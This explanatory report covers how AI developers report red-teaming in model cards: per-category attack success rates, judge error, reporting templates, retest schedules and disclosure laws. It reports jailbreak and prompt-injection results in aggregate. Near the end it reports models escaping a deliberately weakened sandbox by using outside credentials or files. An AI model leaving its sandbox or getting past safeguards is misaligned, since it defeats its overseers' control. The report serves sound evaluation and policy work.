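| Field | Hate speech | Fraud | Suicide and self-harm | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Usable abuse of a protected group | A usable message or plan | Harmful information, or encouragement | Steps toward making or using one |
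| Severity and target bound | Moderate, 5% | High, 1% | Extreme, 0.1% | Extreme, 0.1% |
| Distinct goals | 300 | 500 | 200 long conversations | 400 |
| One attempt, safeguards on | 6, or 2.0% (0.7–4.3%) | 3, or 0.6% (0.1–1.7%) | 2, or 1.0% (0.1–3.6%) | 0 (0–0.9%) |
| Within 100 attempts, safeguards on | Not tested | 14 of 100 goals, or 14% (7.9–22.4%) | Not tested | 0 of 60 goals (0–6.0%) |
| One attempt, safeguards off | 9 (3.0%) | 31 (6.2%) | Not tested | 52 (13%) |
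| Known successes the judge caught | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | No judge: two clinicians read everything | 48 of 52 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9 of 300 | 12 of 300 | Not tested, but 24 of the 200 conversations ended in a bare refusal | 84 of 300 |
| Testers | Staff | Staff and a paid contractor | Outside clinicians | Independent nonprofit |
| Version and dates (2026) | 4.2, October 5–9 | 4.2, October 5–16 | 4.1, September 7–18 | 4.2, October 1–28 |

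The true hate speech rate may exceed the 5% target, even though the interval ends at 4.3%, because the judge caught only 60% of the known successes. Confirming the responses it flagged doesn't recover the ones it missed. Dividing by 0.6 raises the estimate to about 3.3% and the upper end of the interval to about 7%. The card could say: "We confirmed six successes in 300 hate speech requests. Our judge misses about 40% of successes, so the true rate is probably above 3% and may exceed our 5% target."

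For fraud, the problem is repeated attempts. The one-shot ASR is low, although 500 goals were too few to show that it is below 1%. A card could read: "On the released product, 3 of 500 fraud requests succeeded on the first attempt. An automated attacker with 100 attempts per goal achieved 14 of 100 goals, so our safeguards do not reliably stop a fraudster who keeps trying."

The self-harm result is more trustworthy because clinicians, rather than a judge, assessed the replies, but those replies came from an earlier version than the one released. The developer would have to disclose this in the card: "Version 4.1 gave a harmful response in 2 of 200 long conversations about suicide and self-harm, so its true rate could be as high as 3.6%. We have not repeated this test on version 4.2, which we released."

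No biological weapons attack succeeded on the released product, but this result supports only a modest claim: "None of 400 requests succeeded on the released product, which suggests a rate below about 1% but cannot show that we met our 0.1% target. With safeguards off, 52 of the 400 succeeded, so users' safety depends heavily on our filters." The card should also report that the product refused 84 of 300 harmless biology questions, because such refusals hinder researchers and students.

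Across the four categories, 11 of 1,400 first attempts succeeded. The developer could therefore have reported that "over 99% of attacks failed" and omitted the four statements above.

### How two published templates compare

Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what developers should publish after red-teaming. They warned in 2024 that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a developer cites the exercise as assurance without describing what was found or fixed. Researchers have since proposed several reporting templates.

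Kaur's form is the most demanding, with 22 fields, and it applies to tests that found no failures. A laboratory fills it in once per harm category for each model. Many fields concern how strong the evidence from a clean run is. These include how often the same procedure succeeds against a positive control, whether results hold when testers transform the prompts, how well attacks from unfamiliar families work, and how much the test prompts differ from each kind of real use. In the last field, the laboratory reports whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to be conclusive.

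The "claim licensed" field refers to a ladder of increasingly strong claims, as the biological weapons row illustrates. If the developer is worried about a true rate of 1%, 400 independent prompts with no harmful outputs are enough to say that a model with that rate would have passed less than 5% of the time. They fall just short of the 458 needed to cut the odds of a 1% rate, relative to a rate of 0.5%, by a factor of ten. If the developer is worried about a rate of 0.1%, even halving its odds relative to 0.05% takes 1,386 prompts, so the developer can claim only an upper bound. Kaur wants laboratories to report the claim their results support instead of the observation that no harmful outputs appeared.

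Kaur argues that completing the template mostly requires reporting rather than new measurement, which is true of the counts. But testing transformed prompts and unfamiliar attacks takes extra work, and a small developer may never have built a positive control. The template also has no field for the judge's errors, so a laboratory could complete all 22 fields and still publish a badly wrong rate.

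The other template comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper. It examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that 498 had a card of some kind and 376 had safety-specific content. The paper measured coverage by searching for keywords, which probably overstates how much the cards cover. For example, its list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning "capabilit", so a card that only promotes a model's general capabilities could count. The paper also reports that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

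The paper's proposed safety card has a line for each of five attack styles: direct requests, indirect requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. A developer describes the behavior it observed for each, then gives the size of the test set, the judge and the date. Harm categories mostly get tick-boxes, such as one for "refuses suicide method requests". A developer could tick that box whether its model refused 99% of those requests or 80%. Benchmark results are optional, because the paper puts more weight on where a model came from and which other models shaped its training.

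| Information | Reporting row | Kaur | Open-weight safety card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by harm category | Yes | Yes | Tick-boxes for a few areas |
| Counts of successes and trials | Yes | Yes | Test set size, with a jailbreak success rate |
| Similarity between prompts | Distinct goals | Correlation and an adjusted bound | No |
| Positive control | Only indirectly, through safeguards off | Yes | No |
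| Judge | Error rates | No | Type and name |
| Safeguards on and off | Yes | No | Effort needed to bypass them |
| Testers | Yes | No | Internal or external, and how many |
| Untested areas | Yes, as empty cells | Partly | Yes |
| Influence of other models | No | No | Yes |

The row should include something from each template. A developer that reports a clean run should add Kaur's positive control. One that releases a model's weights should add how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off the filters or retrain it. The attack success rate with safeguards on then applies only to users who leave them in place.

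The safety card's designers deliberately kept it fairly short. They cite research on mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They think this is less of a problem for model cards because the readers are technically capable, but they still prefer giving enough detail to alert readers to possible problems over an exhaustive list. Their concern is fair, since 22 fields for each of 20 categories would overwhelm most readers. A developer can address this by printing the counts, rates and supported claim in the card and putting the rest in a linked data file.

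A data file would also make comparison easier. Sidhpurwala and colleagues object that system cards lack a common structure, and they want more of the cards' content to be machine-readable. They propose giving each safety flaw a permanent identifier, like those software companies use for security vulnerabilities. Readers could then follow a flaw from discovery to repair, which a success rate doesn't allow.

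### Anthropic's election results

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 24, 2026) reports results for a single harm category. It names the rules tested, which forbid deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence politics, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting. Anthropic ran 600 prompts and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time.

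Of the 600 prompts, 300 were harmful and 300 were legitimate requests, such as help with campaign material, where complying was appropriate. Including both kinds is good practice, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%. But Anthropic combined them in one percentage, and an attack success rate should count only the 300 harmful prompts as trials. If the prompts were independent and Anthropic ran each of them once, Opus 4.7's clean result gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its attack success rate. A reader who used all 600 prompts would get 0.6%.

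On the same assumption, Sonnet 4.6's 99.8% means one inappropriate response in 600. If the model complied with a harmful request, its attack success rate is 0.3%, with an interval that reaches 1.8%. If it refused a legitimate request, its attack success rate is zero. Anthropic doesn't specify which error occurred.

The results for influence operations, which try to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content, are harder to interpret. In simulated conversations that followed such an operation step by step, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%, but Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations it ran. With 50 per model, Sonnet 4.6 would have failed 5 times and Opus 4.7 3 times. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen more than 70% of the time. With 500 per model, the failures would be 50 and 30, and a split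 at least that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these weaker scores next to the near-perfect ones instead of averaging them together. It says that monitoring and a system prompt further reduce the risk in the deployed models, but it doesn't measure by how much.

Anthropic also tested whether models could run an influence operation on their own, both with and without safeguards. It describes the results in words and gives no counts. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused "nearly every task". Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. Readers need this comparison because it shows that the ability exists and is being held back, but counts would also show how effectively.

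The post gives some of what a reporting row needs: a definition, the total number of prompts and the names of the models. It doesn't give separate counts for the harmful half of the prompts, the number of attempts, the judge and its errors, or the test dates. Anthropic published the method and data for the post's political bias test, so outsiders can repeat it. For the 600 prompts, Anthropic could fill most of the gaps without revealing any prompts, with a sentence such as "Opus 4.7 complied with 0 of 300 harmful requests and refused 0 of 300 legitimate ones, with one attempt at each."

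### When detail could help an attacker

Attack success rates in model cards help people acting in good faith find well-protected models, but they can also help offenders find vulnerable ones. A fraudster who reads that attacks succeed 16% of the time on one product and 1% on another knows which to choose. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* raises this concern about child sexual abuse material.

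A reporting row carries little of this risk because it leaves out the prompts, attack methods and successful responses. Attackers can learn something from a high rate in a named category, but for common harms such as fraud, they can learn the same thing by trying a few products.

Whether the developer can fix the problem matters more. A company that runs its own model can strengthen the filters before it publishes, so the published rate describes a weakness that no longer exists. A developer can't do that for an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they downloaded. According to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, most AI-generated abuse material and most models tuned to produce it derive from open-source models. The objection is therefore strongest for those models, but the developer should delay the release rather than withhold the result.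 Withholding it would leave honest users unaware of the weakness while offenders, who already work together to get around safeguards, find it and share it.

Where the risk is real, a developer has three main options.

A developer can use coarser categories. For example, a model card might report one rate for all chemical and biological weapons to avoid revealing which agent attacks succeed on most often. Averaging within that category can still hide a high rate in one subcategory. The developer can reduce this problem by also reporting the highest subcategory rate without naming the subcategory.

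If testers find a serious weakness in a harm category, the developer can delay publishing the attack success rate until after a fix. The card could report the weakness and give a date by which the developer will publish the rate.

A developer can give the full results to a regulator or auditor and publish a summary. The summary should name the regulator or auditor, describe the kind of information left out, and include that body's own statement on whether the omissions change the conclusion.

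The last option seems best for most severe harms because someone outside the company can check the numbers. Coarser categories are enough when only the subcategory is sensitive, and a delay is enough when a fix is on the way.

### Harms that developers may not test

For some harms the developer has no rate to publish, because measuring it would be a crime. Intentionally generating child sexual abuse material with AI is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, which takes a mainly American view of the law, sets out who may do what:

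| | Possess the material | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only group authorized to run a full test may lack the money or technical expertise to do it. Developers therefore report that they either test substitutes for the real harm, called proxy concepts, or avoid such tests entirely.

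A proxy can show how a model works without giving a success rate for the real harm. An image model might combine two kinds of lawful picture from its training data into something unlawful. To study this risk safely, researchers trained models on pictures of people with black hair and no glasses, and of people with glasses but other hair colors. With only 250 pictures of glasses, about 6% of the training set, they could get the model to combine black hair and glasses in more than a quarter of its images. This suggests that removing most of one ingredient from the training data may not be enough to prevent the combination. But the unlawful combination may be much easier or harder to produce, so its success rate could be very different.

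The paper recommends that governments create a secure, narrowly limited way for vetted institutions to test models for this ability. It acknowledges that this would need strict rules to prevent leaks and misuse and to limit people's exposure to the material. It also recommends that developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for it, but warns that disclosure requirements without clear standards may produce vague statements.

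Until such a scheme exists, a developer should take legal advice before designing any test in this area. It should also keep the category in its model card's table and explain why the number is missing. A fictional image-model developer's entry might read: "Child sexual abuse material: we report no success rate because generating this material would be illegal. We compared our training images with a hotline's digital fingerprints of known material and removed every match. We also tested our filters on 400 lawful proxy requests, and 3 got through. These checks do not measure how often the model would produce the material itself."

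## Re-evaluation schedules and legal duties to publish

A model card describes the results of tests run over a few days or weeks, but people may rely on it for a year or more. A developer therefore needs a schedule for repeating the tests and a public record of what has changed since the last round. Several laws now require part of this, though they leave most of the details to the developer.

### Why results go out of date

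Results often go out of date because the developer changes the product. Retraining can make a model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Changing the system prompt can matter just as much. In SPLX's tests of GPT-5, adding a basic system prompt roughly halved the attack success rate. A careless rewrite could presumably raise it again. Anthropic's safety policy page (2026) describes plans to keep updating its filters as it discovers new jailbreaks, but an update that stops one attack may let another through or block more harmless requests. New tools add harms that earlier tests couldn't have covered.

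A result can also go out of date while the product stays the same, because attackers invent new methods. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". If test prompts leak into training data, for instance when a developer trains on logs that include its own tests, the next version's score on those prompts is unreliable.

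### Triggers and a maximum interval

A developer knows when it changes its product, so it can tie retests to those changes. It may not notice that an attacker has found a new method or that a prompt has leaked, so it also needs a maximum interval between tests. The deadlines below are a matter of judgment and would suit a developer that runs its own model.

| Event | What to test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
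| New or retrained model | Every category | Before release |
| New system prompt or filter | High and extreme harms, plus harmless requests | Before all users get the change |
| New tool, language or type of input | The new cells in the coverage grid | Before launch |
| New attack method or serious incident | The categories it affects | Within two weeks |
| Signs that test prompts have leaked | The same categories, with replacement prompts | Before quoting the old score again |
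| None of these | Current attacks in every category | Every three months for extreme harms, every six for the rest |

The order can change in an emergency. If someone finds a way past the biological weapons filter, the developer should fix the filter first and run the full test afterwards.

A team that adjusts its system prompt every few days can't run thousands of attacks each time, and a short automatic check is enough for most edits. But 30 small edits can add up to a different product, so the team should compare the current version with the last one it fully tested rather than last week's.

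Short intervals between evaluations can lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality testing. That is a fair reason for tests that need weeks of expert preparation, but it is less persuasive for an automated attack on the released product, which a team can rerun in days once it has built the test.

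### Frozen and fresh test sets

A good retest repeats the original test to find out whether the model has changed, and adds a second set of prompts with new attacks to find out how well the model resists today's attackers.

The frozen set keeps the same goals and wordings at every retest, and testers use the same attack method, number of attempts and judge. The fresh set contains new goals and the strongest attacks available when the retest begins. Developers can draw these from abuse monitoring, outside researchers and bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Anthropic already uses bounties and threat intelligence alongside red-teaming to keep track of jailbreaks.

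Because the attacks have changed, the testers should also run the previous version of the product on both sets.

Suppose a developer tests version 1 of its assistant in January on 500 distinct fraud goals, and 30 attacks succeed. It keeps that set of goals unchanged. In July it builds version 2 and writes 500 new goals, using attack methods that have appeared since January. Testers try each goal once with safeguards on, and a person confirms every success.

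| | Frozen set, written in January | Fresh set, written in July |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30 of 500 (6%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Version 2 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

The company could announce that its fraud rate has fallen by two thirds, from 6% to 2%. A critic could reply that the rate on newly written attacks has doubled, from 6% in January to 12% in July. Both would be using real results, and if the prompts are independent, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

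The result for version 1 on the fresh set explains the disagreement. Version 1 had not changed since January, yet July's attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often. The rise must have come from better attacks or easier goals in July, rather than from version 2.

Version 2 may not be much of an improvement either. Suppose only version 1 failed on 30 of the fresh goals and only version 2 failed on 20. If the two versions were equally resistant, a split of those 50 goals at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time. An accurate card could read: "Version 2 resists the attacks we collected in January better than version 1 did. Of 500 attacks we collected in July, 60 succeeded against version 2 and 70 against version 1, which is not clear evidence of improvement."

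If version 1 had failed on only 20 of the fresh goals, however, the update itself would have weakened the product, and the developer should consider going back to version 1.

The developer still has to explain why version 2 did so much better on the frozen set. It may have trained the model on the attacks that succeeded in January, which is a sensible fix but may not help against unfamiliar attacks. Or the frozen prompts may have leaked into the training data. To check for a leak, testers can reword a sample of the prompts while keeping their purpose. If the success rate on that sample returns to about 6%, the model has probably learned the wording. Storing the frozen set away from any system that supplies training data makes a leak less likely.

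July's fresh set can become a second frozen set for the next retest. The team should also keep version 1, its filters and every reply, so that it can rescore old and new results if it replaces the judge. Detecting small changes will still take thousands of prompts.

### A dated change log

Most readers will never see the retest unless the developer adds it to the card. A change log should give the date of each change and whether it was to the model, system prompt, filters or tools. It should also list the categories the developer retested, with counts, and those it did not. When the developer corrects a published figure, it should keep the old one in the log and explain the difference.

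An entry for the fictional assistant might read:

"Version 2 replaced version 1 on July 20. We retrained the model and changed the fraud filter. When we retested fraud on July 6–10, 10 of 500 attacks succeeded on our January set and 60 of 500 on our July set. We did not retest self-harm, so our latest result for it is for version 1. The next full test is due by January 20."

Anthropic's policy page is a useful example of the format, although it records changes to a policy instead of test results. It lists every version since September 2023 with its effective date and, for most of the recent updates, links to a copy with the changes marked. In the entry for April 2, 2026, Anthropic explains that readers had found one definition ambiguous, gives the two possible readings and states which one it meant. The company also admits the three-day delay on this page. Few companies would volunteer such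 a small lapse, and the admission makes the rest of the log more believable.

### Open weights need different promises

Developers can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* adds that they often have no practical way even to monitor what others do with those copies.

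Developers also have little legal control. Of the 500 popular models in the paper, only 106 had documentation that mentioned a usage policy, and 61% used permissive open-source licenses. These licenses grant broad rights to use and modify the model, so a developer has little basis for requiring anyone to install a safer version.

An open-weight developer therefore shouldn't promise to keep the model safe through updates. Because it can't correct a mistake later, its main promise must be about testing before release, including testing against attacks by people who retrain the model or remove its safeguards. It can also promise to publish new weaknesses under the exact name of the version they affect, warn the websites that distribute the model, and release a corrected version for those who want it.

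One advantage of open weights is that anyone can retest exactly the same model years later, because the original file doesn't change. Any increase in successful attacks must then come from better attacks or a different test. Retraining produces a new model, which the old results don't cover.

### Anthropic's reporting cycle

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps that schedule. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and some used only internally. For each threat, it describes the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk.

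Anthropic doesn't publish Risk Reports alongside new models, though it still publishes system cards. It must produce an additional analysis between reports if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

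The policy also covers changes to safeguards, which matter most for how long a red-teaming result stays valid. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices consistent with its Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a filter just after the date a report describes and published its next report six months after that one, outsiders might not learn about the change for seven months.

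In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive about every two months. He also notes that the policy doesn't require a release to wait for a report. The additional analyses partly address the first objection, but Anthropic decides which models are significantly more capable, and a series of modest upgrades might never trigger an analysis.

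In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, welcomes the transparency the reports add but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

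The policy covers only catastrophic risks. It sets no schedule for retesting models for fraud, self-harm or hate speech risks, which Anthropic handles through its usage policy and other research.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardized, up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also keep technical documentation current and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation includes evaluation results and a description of any internal or external red-teaming, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish it.

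The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They also agree to update the report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to publish only a summary of the results, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

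The European Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to an official request. The rule does not cover claims made to the public, so it protects regulators more than readers of a model card.

### California

California's main rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

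The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. A developer could reasonably decide that a new filter or system prompt doesn't count, even though either could greatly change the model's attack success rates. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

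SB 53 also makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own framework. A company that writes "we retest every three months" into its framework could face a penalty for missing a date, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its schedule for Risk Reports isn't necessarily enforceable under the law.

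The rule most relevant to red-teaming claims bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Legislature limited catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

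Suppose a large developer tries 20 fraud prompts, sees no failures and writes that "extensive testing found no fraud risk". The ban almost certainly doesn't apply, because helping someone write scam messages isn't a catastrophic risk under this definition. If the company makes the same claim about biological weapons after 20 prompts, the state's attorney general could argue that it is misleading. The company would probably reply that it wrote the sentence in good faith, and the attorney general would then have to show that the company didn't or that the claim was unreasonable. A penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The ban also covers smaller developers of very large models, but the law's penalty provision names only large developers.

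A developer can withhold details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an incident that should trigger a retest may never become public.

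Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems. It sets requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These laws may make it easier to find a credible auditor, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one.

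### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it shares a template with California's law, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties these laws share, including transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reporting.

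Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements, but requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. It also shortens the usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

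The main addition in the Illinois act is an annual audit of large developers from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that neither California nor New York requires one. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

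This audit checks compliance and doesn't directly measure how well a model resists attack. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. But the auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the act, including its ban on misleading statements. If a model card claims extensive testing for biological weapons, the auditor could compare that claim with the developer's internal results, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

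### Federal action

Federal law could override the state rules. California's SB 53 includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Overriding one would take an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the president that is not enforceable in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

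The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The commission can act against deceptive business practices in general, so its powers could cover a misleading claim about fraud or self-harm testing that falls outside the state bans.

### No required rates or numbers of tests

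| Rule | Testing detail | Outside evaluation | Updates | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Adversarial testing, documented for regulators | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Under the Code, at least every six months for the most capable models | Fines for misleading the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Developer must disclose how far it was involved | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Ban limited to catastrophic risk and framework compliance |
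| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, but machine-readable | As in California, plus an annual compliance audit from 2028 | As in California | As in California |

New York's act follows the same template as the other two state laws. None of the rules in the table requires an attack success rate for each harm category or a minimum number of tests. A developer could therefore summarize its biological weapons testing as "no successful attacks" and omit the number of attempts, as long as the summary wasn't misleading.

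Lawmakers can reasonably object to a fixed minimum because developers could meet it with near-duplicate prompts. A duty to publish the counts of successes and attempts wouldn't have that drawback. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", and adding columns for these two counts would make that verification much easier. California's SB 813 provides for working groups to help identify safety standards, and these groups could also recommend publishing the counts.

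## Checking recent cards against these criteria

Some developers publish counts of attacks and successes even though the laws described above don't require it. Comparing several documents on the same criteria shows which results a reader can check.

This section compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report* from Xiaomi, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models under the name MiMo. Xiaomi's report dates from 2025, so it shows how the company has reported safety tests, not how safe its current models are.

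The table covers the paragraphs on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, harmlessness and agents in Anthropic's executive summary; the change log and sections 4, 5 and 8 of OpenAI's card; and all of Xiaomi's text. "Not stated" applies only to the part named in brackets. The body of Anthropic's card may contain details that its summary leaves out, so the first column does not assess the whole card.

| Question | Claude Opus 5.5, executive summary | GPT-6 Astra, system card | Xiaomi MiMo, safety report |
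|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm categories? | Usage Policy areas, wellbeing and bias (Safeguards); biology (RSP); cybersecurity (Cyber) | Biology, violence and cybersecurity for known jailbreaks (5.1.1); six areas for under-18s (4.1.2) | Seven named, though the stated total is eight (Objectives) |
| How many prompts in each? | Not stated (Safeguards) | Not stated in the text on jailbreaks (5.1.1); 1,810 prompt injections in total (5.2) | Not stated; 500 scenarios in total (Objectives) |
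| How many attempts? | Not stated (Agentic safety) | Up to 15 for prompt injection (5.2); a range of budgets for jailbreaks (5.1.2) | Not stated (Framework) |
| Which judge and error rate? | Not stated (Safeguards) | Scoring rule given, but no judge or error rate in the text (5.1.2) | Scoring rule given, but no judge or error rate (Framework) |
| Safeguards on or off? | Off for agent tests (Agentic safety) | Off for jailbreaks (5.1); on for Gray Swan's test (5.2) | Not stated (Framework) |
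| Which outsiders, with what access? | "External testing", with no names or terms (RSP) | Gray Swan (5.2); UK AISI (8.8); Apollo Research, for three days (8.8.1) | None mentioned (whole report) |
| What uncertainty? | One result "within the margin of error" (Safeguards) | 95% intervals for known jailbreaks (5.1.1) | Limits described in words, with no intervals (Objectives) |
| What retest date? | Not stated (RSP) | Past changes dated, but no next test (Change log) | Not stated (Conclusion) |

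### Headline claims without counts

Anthropic's summary openly reports results, including declines, that a pooled rate could have hidden. In single-message tests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it acted as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

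But the summary describes these changes only in words, so a reader can't tell whether "slightly lower" means one extra harmful reply in a thousand or one in twenty. Anthropic also says a small decline on election integrity is within the margin of error, which is reassuring only if the test was large. With 100 prompts per model, a rise from 2 failures to 6 would be within the margin of error, even though the failure rate had tripled.

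OpenAI's equivalent is its *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the Astra card. It attributes the model's resistance to jailbreaks partly to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The overview doesn't report how many people took part, how long they spent or how many jailbreaks they found. The only test size it gives is for a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

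The body of a card is often much better. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, as quoted by VentureBeat, reports that attackers in browser tests hijacked the model in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 states that results come from the public version of the model unless otherwise specified, and that many of the tests for dangerous capabilities used whichever version scored highest, which is a sensible precaution.

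Some claims are also stronger in the announcement than in the card. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as "more resistant". The difference is small, and the stronger wording may well be accurate, but someone who reads only the announcement won't know that some results were similar.

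In the summary, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. Without a measure of how hard people searched, this shows only that the testing found no such jailbreak. It doesn't support an estimate of the chance that someone else will find one.

### Rewriting one result from each developer

**Anthropic.** In the Opus 5.5 announcement, Anthropic also claims that the model is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. This can be checked against a result published in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two newer versions of its most capable model, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test that included Opus 5.5.

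Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed environment in which a model can run code) that it had deliberately weakened. A model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3% is about 59 of 1,800 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 4.2%. An accurate version of the claim would be "In more than 1,800 tests that tempted the model to leave a weakened sandbox, Opus 5.5 did so about 3% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1." The evidence for that improvement is strong. Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% is lower than Opus 5.5's by only three or four scenarios, which is no reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 on this point.

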